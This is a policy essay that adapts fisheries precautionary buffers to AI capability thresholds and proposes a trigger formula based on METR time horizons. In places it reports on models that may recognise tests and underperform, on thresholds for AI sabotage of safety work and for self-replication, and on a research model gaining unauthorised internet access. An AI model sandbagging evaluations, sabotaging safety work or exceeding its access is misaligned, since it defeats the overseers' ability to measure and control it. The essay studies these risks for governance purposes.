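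In principle, a developer would work out the capability threshold from a risk threshold. Suppose that 100 groups a year try to make a biological weapon and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, so the yearly risk is about 0.1%. If society accepts an increase of 0.1 percentage points, the capability threshold is the ability to double a group's chance of success. But if there are 300 groups, a model with that ability adds 0.3 points. Nobody knows the number of groups well, so Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds without dictating them. They also warn that a hard limit on estimated risk gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. American fishery councils face a similar temptation when they choose P*.

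### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic's first policy set its margin in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. The company was to test a model each time its effective compute had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. The tests were supposed to trigger a warning while the model's effective compute was still a factor of six below the level needed for the dangerous capability. A model just below the warning threshold could therefore grow fourfold before the next test and still be a factor of 1.5 below that level.

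The buffer mainly covered the time between tests, much as the Pacific council's growing sigma covers the time between stock assessments. Only the remaining factor of 1.5 allowed for a test that understated what the model could do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example in which effective compute grows ninefold a year. At that pace, a sixfold increase would take almost ten months, or about five if AI doubled the rate of progress.

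The buffer was hard to apply because the limit was defined as a capability and the margin as an amount of compute, and nobody could reliably convert one into the other. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and that it had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It thought this posed little risk while capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions later.

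The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from October 2024, stated the margin in words. The company could release a model with its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Staff had to make that case for each model and informally estimate how further training would change the results.

The same revision turned one limit into an early trigger. Under the first version, a model that could copy itself and survive without human help would have required stronger safeguards automatically. Anthropic decided that this ability, at least at the level it had first considered, was less dangerous than it had assumed. A model that reached that level would now lead to more tests and faster work on safeguards.

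### What the frameworks require

Some frameworks separate a warning line from a limit, but only Anthropic's first policy put a number on the distance.

| Framework | Limit | Earlier trigger | Size of the gap | What happens in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Capabilities that require the next safety level | Warning tests | Sixfold effective compute | Prepare safeguards, or pause |
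| Anthropic, July 2026 | Four capability thresholds | No general one | Not stated | Regular risk reports |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High" and "Critical" capability | Scores on automated tests | Not stated | Closer investigation |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Critical capability levels | Alert threshold | Meant to last until the next test | Response plan |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, July 2025 | Red lines | Yellow lines | Not stated | Safeguards and controlled release |

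Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, revised it in July, and still listed the July version as current on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026). Two of the policy's four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons and one for new ones. The third concerns AI systems with enough access and autonomy to sabotage safety work, and the fourth, systems that automate research.

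The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do at each threshold. Anthropic does not promise to meet the industry standard alone, because if it paused while others continued, the least careful developers might set the pace. For its most capable models, it promises to delay if it has a clear lead, or if all its competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that earlier versions had committed the company to pause if its safeguards were not ready before the next level. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls flexibility the new policy's basic design principle and accuses Anthropic of breaking promises that people had relied on when making important decisions.

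The sabotage threshold comes closest to a harvest control rule. It applies as soon as sabotage is plausible. At that point, a simple argument that the model lacks the ability may be enough. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, developers should add monitoring, restrictions and evidence about the model's behaviour. The requirements increase gradually, like the cuts in fishing mortality when a stock is below MSY Btrigger, but no formula sets how fast.

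The research threshold is harder to use as a warning. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automated research. The company can act on an expected doubling, but if it waits to observe one, the acceleration will already be under way. Fisheries scientists likewise could usually identify MSY only after fishing had passed it. Anthropic clarified or revised this threshold in April and July 2026 and concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". It says earlier or more measurable thresholds "may be sensible" but doesn't set any. The 2025 version of the policy had two levels for AI research, and the lower one was the ability to automate entry-level work.

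OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before release for models with High capability, and also during development for models with Critical capability. High therefore works as an early trigger for Critical, but the gap between them is defined only by the descriptions of the two levels. In August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework because its model Astra had come close to the Critical level for cyberattacks. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for three stages: containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during use by staff, and protection against misuse after release. These safeguards depend on the model's stage and apply whether or not it is near a threshold.

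Google DeepMind has used an alert threshold in its tests as an early warning since its first framework, in 2024. The threshold is set low enough that a model should not reach the dangerous level before the next round of tests. At the time, the company aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of further tuning. Like Anthropic's original buffer, the gap between the threshold and the dangerous level allows for growth between tests, but Google DeepMind did not publish the size of the gap.

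### The safety margin in the EU Code

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires signatories to add a safety margin that suits the risk when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. They must also define measurable levels of risk, usually in terms of capabilities, including at least one level that the model has not reached. Developers can sign the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have done so.

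The margin has to account for three kinds of uncertainty. First, the model may improve after the assessment, for instance because users find better ways to prompt it. Second, the assessment may be wrong. On this point, the Code mentions both tests that fail to draw out a model's full ability and the past accuracy of similar assessments. Third, safeguards may fail or be bypassed.

The Code's reference to past accuracy resembles the 2002 proposal by ICES's study group to base margins on past errors. But the Code gives no accepted probability, formula or minimum margin, so its requirement is closer to the Fish Stocks Agreement's "very low" risk than to a 5% rule. Two signatories can test the same capability with the same error, choose very different margins, and both argue that theirs is appropriate.

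A company can also meet the requirement outside its main framework. Anthropic uses separate documents to address legal obligations that go beyond its policy, so it may have a numerical margin even though the policy doesn't include one.

### Safeguards for capabilities that nobody could rule out

In practice, developers have created a margin by acting before they were sure that a model had crossed a threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, a set of safeguards that includes filters on dangerous biology questions and tighter security for the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic had not concluded that Opus 4 was over the threshold, but it could not rule that out, as it had for every earlier model. In one trial, people who used Opus 4 to draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only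 the internet. Anthropic released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day without the ASL-3 safeguards.

OpenAI followed in July 2025, treating ChatGPT agent as having High biological capability without definite evidence that it did. In February 2026 it did the same for GPT-5.3-Codex's cyberattack capability. Google DeepMind's alert threshold worked as planned in 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached it for cyberattacks while still below the critical level, and the company responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards.

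Anthropic's threshold for AI research led to a milder response. In February 2026 the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, similar to the one required when a model crosses the threshold. It had promised such reports for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

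In the most recent case, the limit was reached within weeks of the warning. OpenAI first judged that Astra might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks, and on 1 September 2026 *Path to Astra* announced that the model had reached it. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level. With the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. The warning gave OpenAI time to gather evidence, but little time to build new safeguards.

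An incident can also lead a company to pause work. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

Activating safeguards when nobody can rule out a capability rightly puts the burden of proof on showing that the capability is absent. ICES took the same approach with its 20% buffer for data-limited stocks. The margin also widens when tests are poor, because a poor test rules out less. But no company has published how low the probability of a capability must be for it to count as ruled out. One team might activate safeguards at a 5% chance that the model is over the threshold and another at 40%, and outsiders could not tell which standard either team used.

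Early activation has drawbacks. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the filters on Claude Fable 5, a later Anthropic model, stopped so much legitimate biology that the company cut the number of blocks by about 85% in August 2026. It continued to block work, such as virology and toxicology, that could also help an attacker. Anthropic also limits the disruption to legitimate work by releasing one model in two forms. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing biomedical or cybersecurity work can apply for Mythos. At OpenAI, new monitoring adds a computing overhead of about 20%.

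### Limits on the pace of development

Capability thresholds limit a state, as Blim does for the size of a fish stock. In late 2026 Anthropic began to add limits on a rate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company thinks rules on dangerous models may need to be paired with rules on the pace of research.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human guidance. The company has voluntarily taken some first steps. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making future models more capable. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that the wait could grow over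 time. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has also paused general releases of new advanced models.

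If effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in the policy's example, it rises by 9% in two weeks and 29% in six. Both delays are therefore small beside the sixfold margin of 2023. They are meant to give staff time to work on safeguards, whereas the old margin was meant to keep a model from reaching a threshold unnoticed. A rate limit is also easier to check, since anyone with access to the company's records can see whether 14 days have passed.

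### What outside evaluators found

In the broadest independent review, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54%.

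All twelve frameworks scored below 25% on defining how much risk they accept. Many of their thresholds use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. A fisheries-style margin requires an accepted probability and an estimate of error, and these frameworks lack the accepted probability. Stelling and colleagues think thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities could appear unexpectedly. Such margins would allow for sudden growth in capabilities, and a further margin would be needed for errors in the tests.

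The scores warrant some caution. SaferAI's benchmark comes from an earlier framework whose lead author also worked on the review, and the scores measure companies' written commitments, which may differ from their practice. The review also predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. But it would be hard to attribute the review's finding on accepted risk to strict marking, since no company had even a quarter of what the criteria required.

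Anthropic's own account suggests that its test errors may run in one direction. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists several limitations of its case on misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes, recognise tests more often than it thinks, or change suddenly as they grow. Each of these would make a model look safer than it is. A margin based on the scatter between repeated tests would not account for such a bias, just as Bpa did not account for the bias in assessments of depleted stocks. The report states its main conclusions on misalignment in phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely", which later evidence can hardly prove wrong.

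### Why developers avoid fixed numbers

Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer mainly because the science of evaluations was not mature enough to determine how wide a buffer should be, though it still described a precise buffer as an "aspirational goal". It also found that tests fixed in advance go out of date and can miss new dangers or set off alarms too early. Its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand, and testing every three months had led staff to prioritize frequency over quality.

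OpenAI gives a similar reason for the limits of its safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (OpenAI, September 2026) calls for safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. But OpenAI doubts that the arguments can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The independent researchers Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) partly agree. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, they find that rapid technical change has left the field without a stable scientific consensus, but they also warn that some emerging safety practices may undermine established risk management.

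These are good reasons to distrust any particular number, but weaker reasons to publish none. Anthropic's factor of six looked precise, but the company could not show that its tests provided a margin that large. ICES had written down both its early margins and the risk they were supposed to represent, so scientists could discover that the margins were too narrow.

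## Setting a buffered limit for AI risk

Nobody appears to have published a version of the fisheries rules for AI, so the rule below is a proposal. *Using machine learning to inform harvest control rule design* (2024) does the reverse, using AI to design rules for fishing.

Researchers have borrowed more from other industries than from fisheries. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, look for lessons in nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) contains the proposal most similar to a fisheries buffer. It adapts Basel III, the international rules on bank capital, to propose safety buffers that tighten when AI capabilities advance quickly and relax when progress slows. An index of recent progress would force a public, reasoned decision about the buffer but would not set it automatically.

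### A limit on a scale that tests can measure

A limit such as "severe harm" needs a scale before anyone can put a numerical margin on it, and few dangerous capabilities have such a scale. The best-known scale for AI is described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR records how long skilled professionals take to complete a set of software tasks. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time.

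Suppose a regulator sets the limit at a time horizon of 100 hours, beyond which a model needs much stronger safeguards. The number is only an illustration. A real limit would need an argument about harm, such as one based on how long a skilled team takes to prepare a serious cyberattack.

The limit would also have to allow for the difference between test tasks and real work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, which puts their 50% horizon on that work at a few hours at most. The gap between METR-based estimates and real work looks even larger at an 80% success rate, where Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that the estimates are 33 times the horizon on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times the horizon on Google's.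 Naam converted scores on a general capability index into time horizons, and acknowledges the objection that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. But even a much smaller gap would matter. If an attack takes 100 hours of messy real work, the matching limit on METR's scale could be several hundred hours, and a margin for measurement error would not correct for that difference.

Fisheries managers set limits on both stock size and fishing rate, and an AI rule could likewise limit both capability and the pace of progress. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes a common threshold based on how fast AI is progressing. It argues that faster progress could justify extra safety measures whatever the cause, since other risks, such as cyberattacks, would also grow faster. The paper calls its threshold conservative because it is backward-looking and can show a breach only after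 progress has sped up. Precautionary rules in fisheries, by contrast, require action before anyone is sure. A threshold on the pace of progress is therefore a useful addition to a limit on capability, but a poor substitute for one.

### A probability that depends on whether a crossing can be undone

American councils accept a 45% chance of overfishing in a given year, while ICES accepts only a 5% chance of a stock falling below Blim, because stocks recover much more easily from a year of overfishing. Nuclear regulators also set a stricter limit for the worse outcome. Behrens and Özcan report that American reactor operators must keep the yearly risk of core damage below 1 in 10,000, and the risk of a large radioactive release below 1 in a million.

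For AI, the acceptable chance of crossing a limit depends on whether the developer can withdraw the model. A regulator might accept a 25% chance if the model runs on the company's own servers and the company can shut it down quickly, but 1% or less if thousands of people have downloaded the weights, because the company cannot recall them. The illustration uses a 5% chance.

This probability is the chance of exceeding a chosen limit, and the chance of harm may be much higher or lower, depending on how well the limit was set.

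### Measuring sigma with rival teams

The best way to estimate sigma would be to adapt the method of Ralston and colleagues, who compared successive assessments of the same fish stock. Several teams would test the same model, each with its own tasks, its own timings of humans doing those tasks, and its own software for giving the model tools. If three teams estimated the model's time horizon at 8, 12 and 20 hours, the standard deviation of the natural logarithms would be 0.46. Pooling these deviations across many models would give a sigma that includes differences in method as well as chance variation.

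Repeating one team's test would miss most of this error. METR runs each model six times on each task. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. The result therefore depends heavily on which tasks are chosen, and running the same tasks again would not measure that effect.

Even estimates from a single team already have wide intervals. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the error is log-normal, the width of that interval implies a sigma of 0.64. But the interval is lopsided, and its upper half alone implies 0.87. The higher figure matters more here because the danger is that a model is more capable than it looks.

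Part of the uncertainty comes from the human timings. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that METR's analysis treats them as exact, and that allowing for their uncertainty widens the intervals by 14%. The problem is probably worse for longer tasks. METR added longer tasks in November 2026, and Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that most of the human times in the new set are estimates.

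The illustration's sigma of 0.5 is therefore on the low side.

### Allowing for growth before the next test

AI time horizons double between assessments, which fish stocks rarely do. In November 2026 they were doubling about every 3.6 months, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). At that rate, if six months pass before the next test can lead to action, the horizon will have grown by a factor of 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2.

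With L as the limit, D as the delay and T as the doubling time, the reading at which developers must start to act is

trigger = L / (exp(z × sigma) × 2^(D/T)).

For a 5% probability and a sigma of 0.5, the measurement margin is exp(1.645 × 0.5), or about 2.3, which lowers 100 hours to 44. Dividing the 44 hours by 3.2 to allow for growth gives a trigger of about 14 hours.

The delay lowers the trigger more than measurement error does. A perfect test with the same delay would allow a trigger of 31 hours, while the imperfect test with no delay would allow 44. The margin for measurement error equals 4.3 months of growth, and the delay equals six. Measurement error would have the larger effect only if sigma were above 0.70, which the upper half of the Opus 4.6 interval would suggest.

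| Change to the illustration | Trigger |
|---|---|
| None (5% probability, sigma 0.5, six-month delay, doubling every 3.6 months) | 14 hours |
| Delay of three months | 25 hours |
| Sigma of 0.64 | 11 hours |
| Sigma of 1.0 | 6 hours |
| Probability of 25% | 22 hours |
| Probability of 1% | 10 hours |
| Doubling every 7 months | 24 hours |
| Doubling every 2.5 months | 8 hours |

Extra caution requires a smaller sacrifice here than in a fishery. Tightening the standard from 5% to 1% brings the trigger forward by less than two months. For a well-studied American fish stock, even a 5% standard would cut each year's catch by 45%.

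An out-of-date growth rate is more dangerous. Cotra writes that horizons doubled slightly less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. A regulator who used a doubling time of seven months would have set the trigger at 24 hours. At the newer growth rate, a model that reached that trigger would have a 30% chance of being over the limit six months later.

Growth is also uneven. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and had about 2.4 times its horizon, compared with 1.6 times on the current trend. The rule can treat this unevenness as another source of error and combine it with sigma by adding the squares, as in the integrated American method. If growth over six months has a sigma of 0.3, the combined sigma is 0.58 and the trigger falls to 12 hours.

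The formula assumes that each doubling takes about as long as the last. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AIs and found that this is unlikely for short tasks. Difficulty hardly rises as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes, so getting from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling of task length. A trend from recent models is therefore a better guide than one that includes the years when models' horizons were under 30 minutes.

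Google DeepMind's framework mentions a "safety buffer" against growth between tests. Stelling and colleagues point out that the framework never defines this buffer or explains what determines how often tests take place, both of which the formula would do.

### Errors that every test shares

Sigma covers disagreement between tests, but not an error common to all of them. ErnestScribbler found one possible example. METR bases most human times on successful attempts, and accounting for failed attempts raises AI horizons by 28 to 47%. If the true horizons are that much higher, the 5% risk in the illustration becomes 12 to 19%. A systematic error in human timings as large as the spread between individual people would move horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3. If the true horizons are higher by that factor, the error uses up the whole measurement margin and the risk rises to 51%.

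Some errors can make models look more capable than they are. METR, for example, thinks its human times are probably too long, because its testers know less about each task than people who do such work every day. Weak test set-ups make models look less capable, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* notes that if better tools or more computing would have raised a result, that result is only a lower bound.

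A model may also recognise that it is being tested and hold back, as Anthropic's August risk report acknowledged. If its measured horizon is only half its real one, the 5% risk becomes 40%. If it holds back consistently, its results will also agree closely, which would make sigma smaller and move the trigger closer to the limit even though the tests are less trustworthy.

One check is to compare a model's performance in tests with its performance in ordinary use, where it has less reason to suspect an evaluation. A model that does much better in ordinary use is probably underperforming in the tests. The internal figures from OpenAI and Google show models doing worse in ordinary use. This is somewhat reassuring for ordinary software tasks, but very little reassurance for dangerous capabilities, where a model might have more reason to hold back and developers can't observe much legitimate use.

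The rule needs a separate allowance for bias, like the recovery factor that American officials use for dolphins and seals. Dividing the trigger by 2.3 would lower it from 14 hours to 6. That is a large reduction for a bias nobody has confirmed, so the factor should depend on how well each developer can rule out underperformance.

### A response written in advance

An AI rule can shorten the time to the next test where ICES would lower the fishing rate. In the illustration, the next test must take place before the expected horizon reaches 44 hours, when there is a 5% chance of being over the limit.

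| Measured horizon | Next test due within | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Below 14 hours | 6 months | Nothing further |
| 14 hours | 6 months | Start building the stronger safeguards |
| 20 hours | 4 months | Show progress on the safeguards |
| 27 hours | 2.5 months | Test the safeguards against outside attackers |
| 35 hours | 5 weeks | Have the safeguards ready |
| 44 hours or more | Before any further training | Stop increasing capability until the safeguards work |

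The response increases gradually, so no single reading causes a sudden halt. This also weakens the temptation to keep a model just below a threshold, which *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* raises as an objection to fixed thresholds. The trigger also moves, falling when growth speeds up.

METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, partly because people have to check whether it cheated. In the illustration, above about 40 hours, growth would use up the remaining margin within two weeks, so testing more often would no longer help.

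Faisal reports that the best models in November 2026 could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the illustrative rule would have required developers to start on safeguards about five and a half months earlier. A rule of this kind has to take effect early because, at the current rate of growth, the best models would go from a horizon of 40 hours to the limit of 100 hours in less than five months. The 100-hour limit is invented, so this does not show that the November models are dangerous.

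An early trigger lets people act while their measurements are still reliable. METR warned that its older set of tasks was unreliable above 16 hours, so that set could have supported a decision at the 14-hour trigger but could not have shown whether a model had reached 100 hours.

### Trying the rule on artificial models

The 5% in the illustration describes only the worst case, a reading just below the trigger. Most models would be further from the limit when tested, and earlier tests might already have given a warning. The figure therefore needs to be checked with the kind of simulation that whale scientists ran.

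The table gives the calculated chance that AI crosses the 100-hour limit before any test result reaches the trigger. The calculation assumes that horizons grow steadily, tests take place every six months, their errors are independent, and a reading at the trigger leads to an immediate and effective response.

| Conditions | Trigger at 14 hours | Trigger at 22 hours |
|---|---|---|
| All the assumptions hold | 0.6% | 5% |
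| Horizons double every 2.5 months instead of 3.6 | 5% | 17% |
| Every test reads too low by a factor of 2.3 | 16% | 42% |
| Both | 33% | 58% |

If every assumption held, a regulator could set the trigger at 22 hours, postponing action by about two and a half months, and still have only a 5% chance of missing the crossing. But if the tests read too low, the later trigger would miss the crossing 42% of the time, compared with 16% for the earlier one. The earlier trigger looks wasteful in the first row but is worthwhile in the others.

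A full simulation would add AI models that improve in jumps, tests that run late, safeguards that fail and developers who go beyond what the rule allows. Regulators would then adjust the trigger until it performed acceptably under all the conditions they considered plausible. A simulation covers only the failures its designers include, as ICES found when a fuller simulation gave lower safe fishing rates than EQSIM.

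### Who estimates, who chooses and who may move the limit

AI governance could divide responsibilities as American fisheries management does between scientists and councils. Independent evaluators would estimate the error, the growth rate and any bias, and a regulator would choose the limit and the acceptable probability of exceeding it. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is acceptable, and that setting a threshold in advance helps prevent motivated reasoning. Governments already set acceptable risk in the four industries that Behrens and Özcan studied, but AI companies still mainly govern themselves.

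The regulator should see how the trigger changes with the probability, but should choose a probability before anyone tests the next model. Otherwise it can look at the result and pick one that lets the model through.

The dispute over the new limit for northern cod showed that changes to a limit also need rules. An AI regulator could review the limit on fixed dates, publish the evidence, and report each model's status under both the old and new limits for a year or two after any change. It should not raise the limit because a model has just reached the trigger.

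Changes to the test can also move a model across a limit. METR corrected a statistical mistake in its horizon estimates in March 2026. If it also adopted ErnestScribbler's treatment of failed attempts, a model's estimated horizon would rise from 14 hours to between 18 and 21 hours without the model having improved. Much as De Cárdenas and colleagues proposed for fish stocks, the regulator could define the limit as a multiple of a reference model's horizon and have evaluators retest that model whenever the method changes.

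### Where AI differs from a fish stock

AI has no record of past collapses from which to fit a limit. Fisheries managers faced a similar problem, since ICES could not fit a limit for most of its stocks and often used the lowest biomass on record instead.

The AI counterpart of that fallback is the highest capability that people have used widely without serious harm. ICES's experience suggests treating it as a trigger for caution rather than as the limit. This level also shifts over time, a problem ICES knows well. Each more capable release that goes well raises it, just as further overfishing lowers the lowest observed biomass, so developers could grow steadily more confident as they approach a real danger.

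Because there have been no collapses, the limit is a matter of judgement. Evaluators can still base the margin on measurements, since they can measure the rate of growth and the disagreement between tests without waiting for a disaster.

A more serious difference is that fish usually return if managers close a fishery in time, but a released AI capability remains after development stops. *Why AGI is not like climate change* adds that a country that cheats by overfishing reduces what it can gain, whereas an AI developer who races ahead keeps or extends its lead. The essay also argues that a race to advanced AI may have only one round, and that everyone can see a fishery collapse while failures inside an AI company stay hidden.

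The last of these contrasts is overstated, since Canadian scientists badly overestimated the northern cod before it collapsed. AI development has also not been a single round so far, because new models arrive every few months and each gives evaluators a chance to correct the rule. The point about cheating is much stronger, because the mackerel countries exceeded the scientific advice even though they risked losing their own catch, and AI developers lack that restraint. A voluntary rule would probably fail under competition, so the trigger needs a regulator who can enforce it on all the leading developers.

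Because crossing the limit may be irreversible, the chance that any developer crosses it also matters. If ten developers each have an independent 5% chance of crossing, the chance that at least one does is 40%. To keep the total at 5%, each developer's chance would have to be about 0.5%, which lowers the illustrative trigger to 9 hours. Probabilities this small depend on the shape of the error distribution, which nobody knows well enough, so a regulator should not rely heavily on the exact figure.

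When applied to AI, the rule has no equivalent of the rebuilding plan, which fisheries managers use when a stock is already below its limit. A developer can withdraw a hosted model, but rivals may soon have the same capability, and then the only remaining response is to strengthen society's defences. This makes the early trigger and the allowance for growth more important.

AI developers also often measure the risks of their own systems. Fisheries science has the same weakness when it relies on catches reported by fishing boats, and this affected mackerel assessments. But fisheries scientists also have their own research vessels, while outside AI evaluators usually need a company's permission to study its most capable models and internal data.

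In autumn 2026 Anthropic gave METR extensive access to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. Naam calls this irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon, and praises the more detailed data in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Anthropic's concern is real, and fisheries have no equivalent, because publishing a fish survey does not reduce the stock.

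An evaluator can use this method with evidence that the public never sees, but outsiders then can't check its estimate of sigma. One remedy is to copy the Pacific council, which doubles sigma for stocks with less data. If a developer withheld evidence from its evaluators, the regulator could raise sigma from 0.5 to 1.0, which would lower the trigger from 14 hours to 6. The developer would then have to open its records or start on safeguards more than four months earlier.
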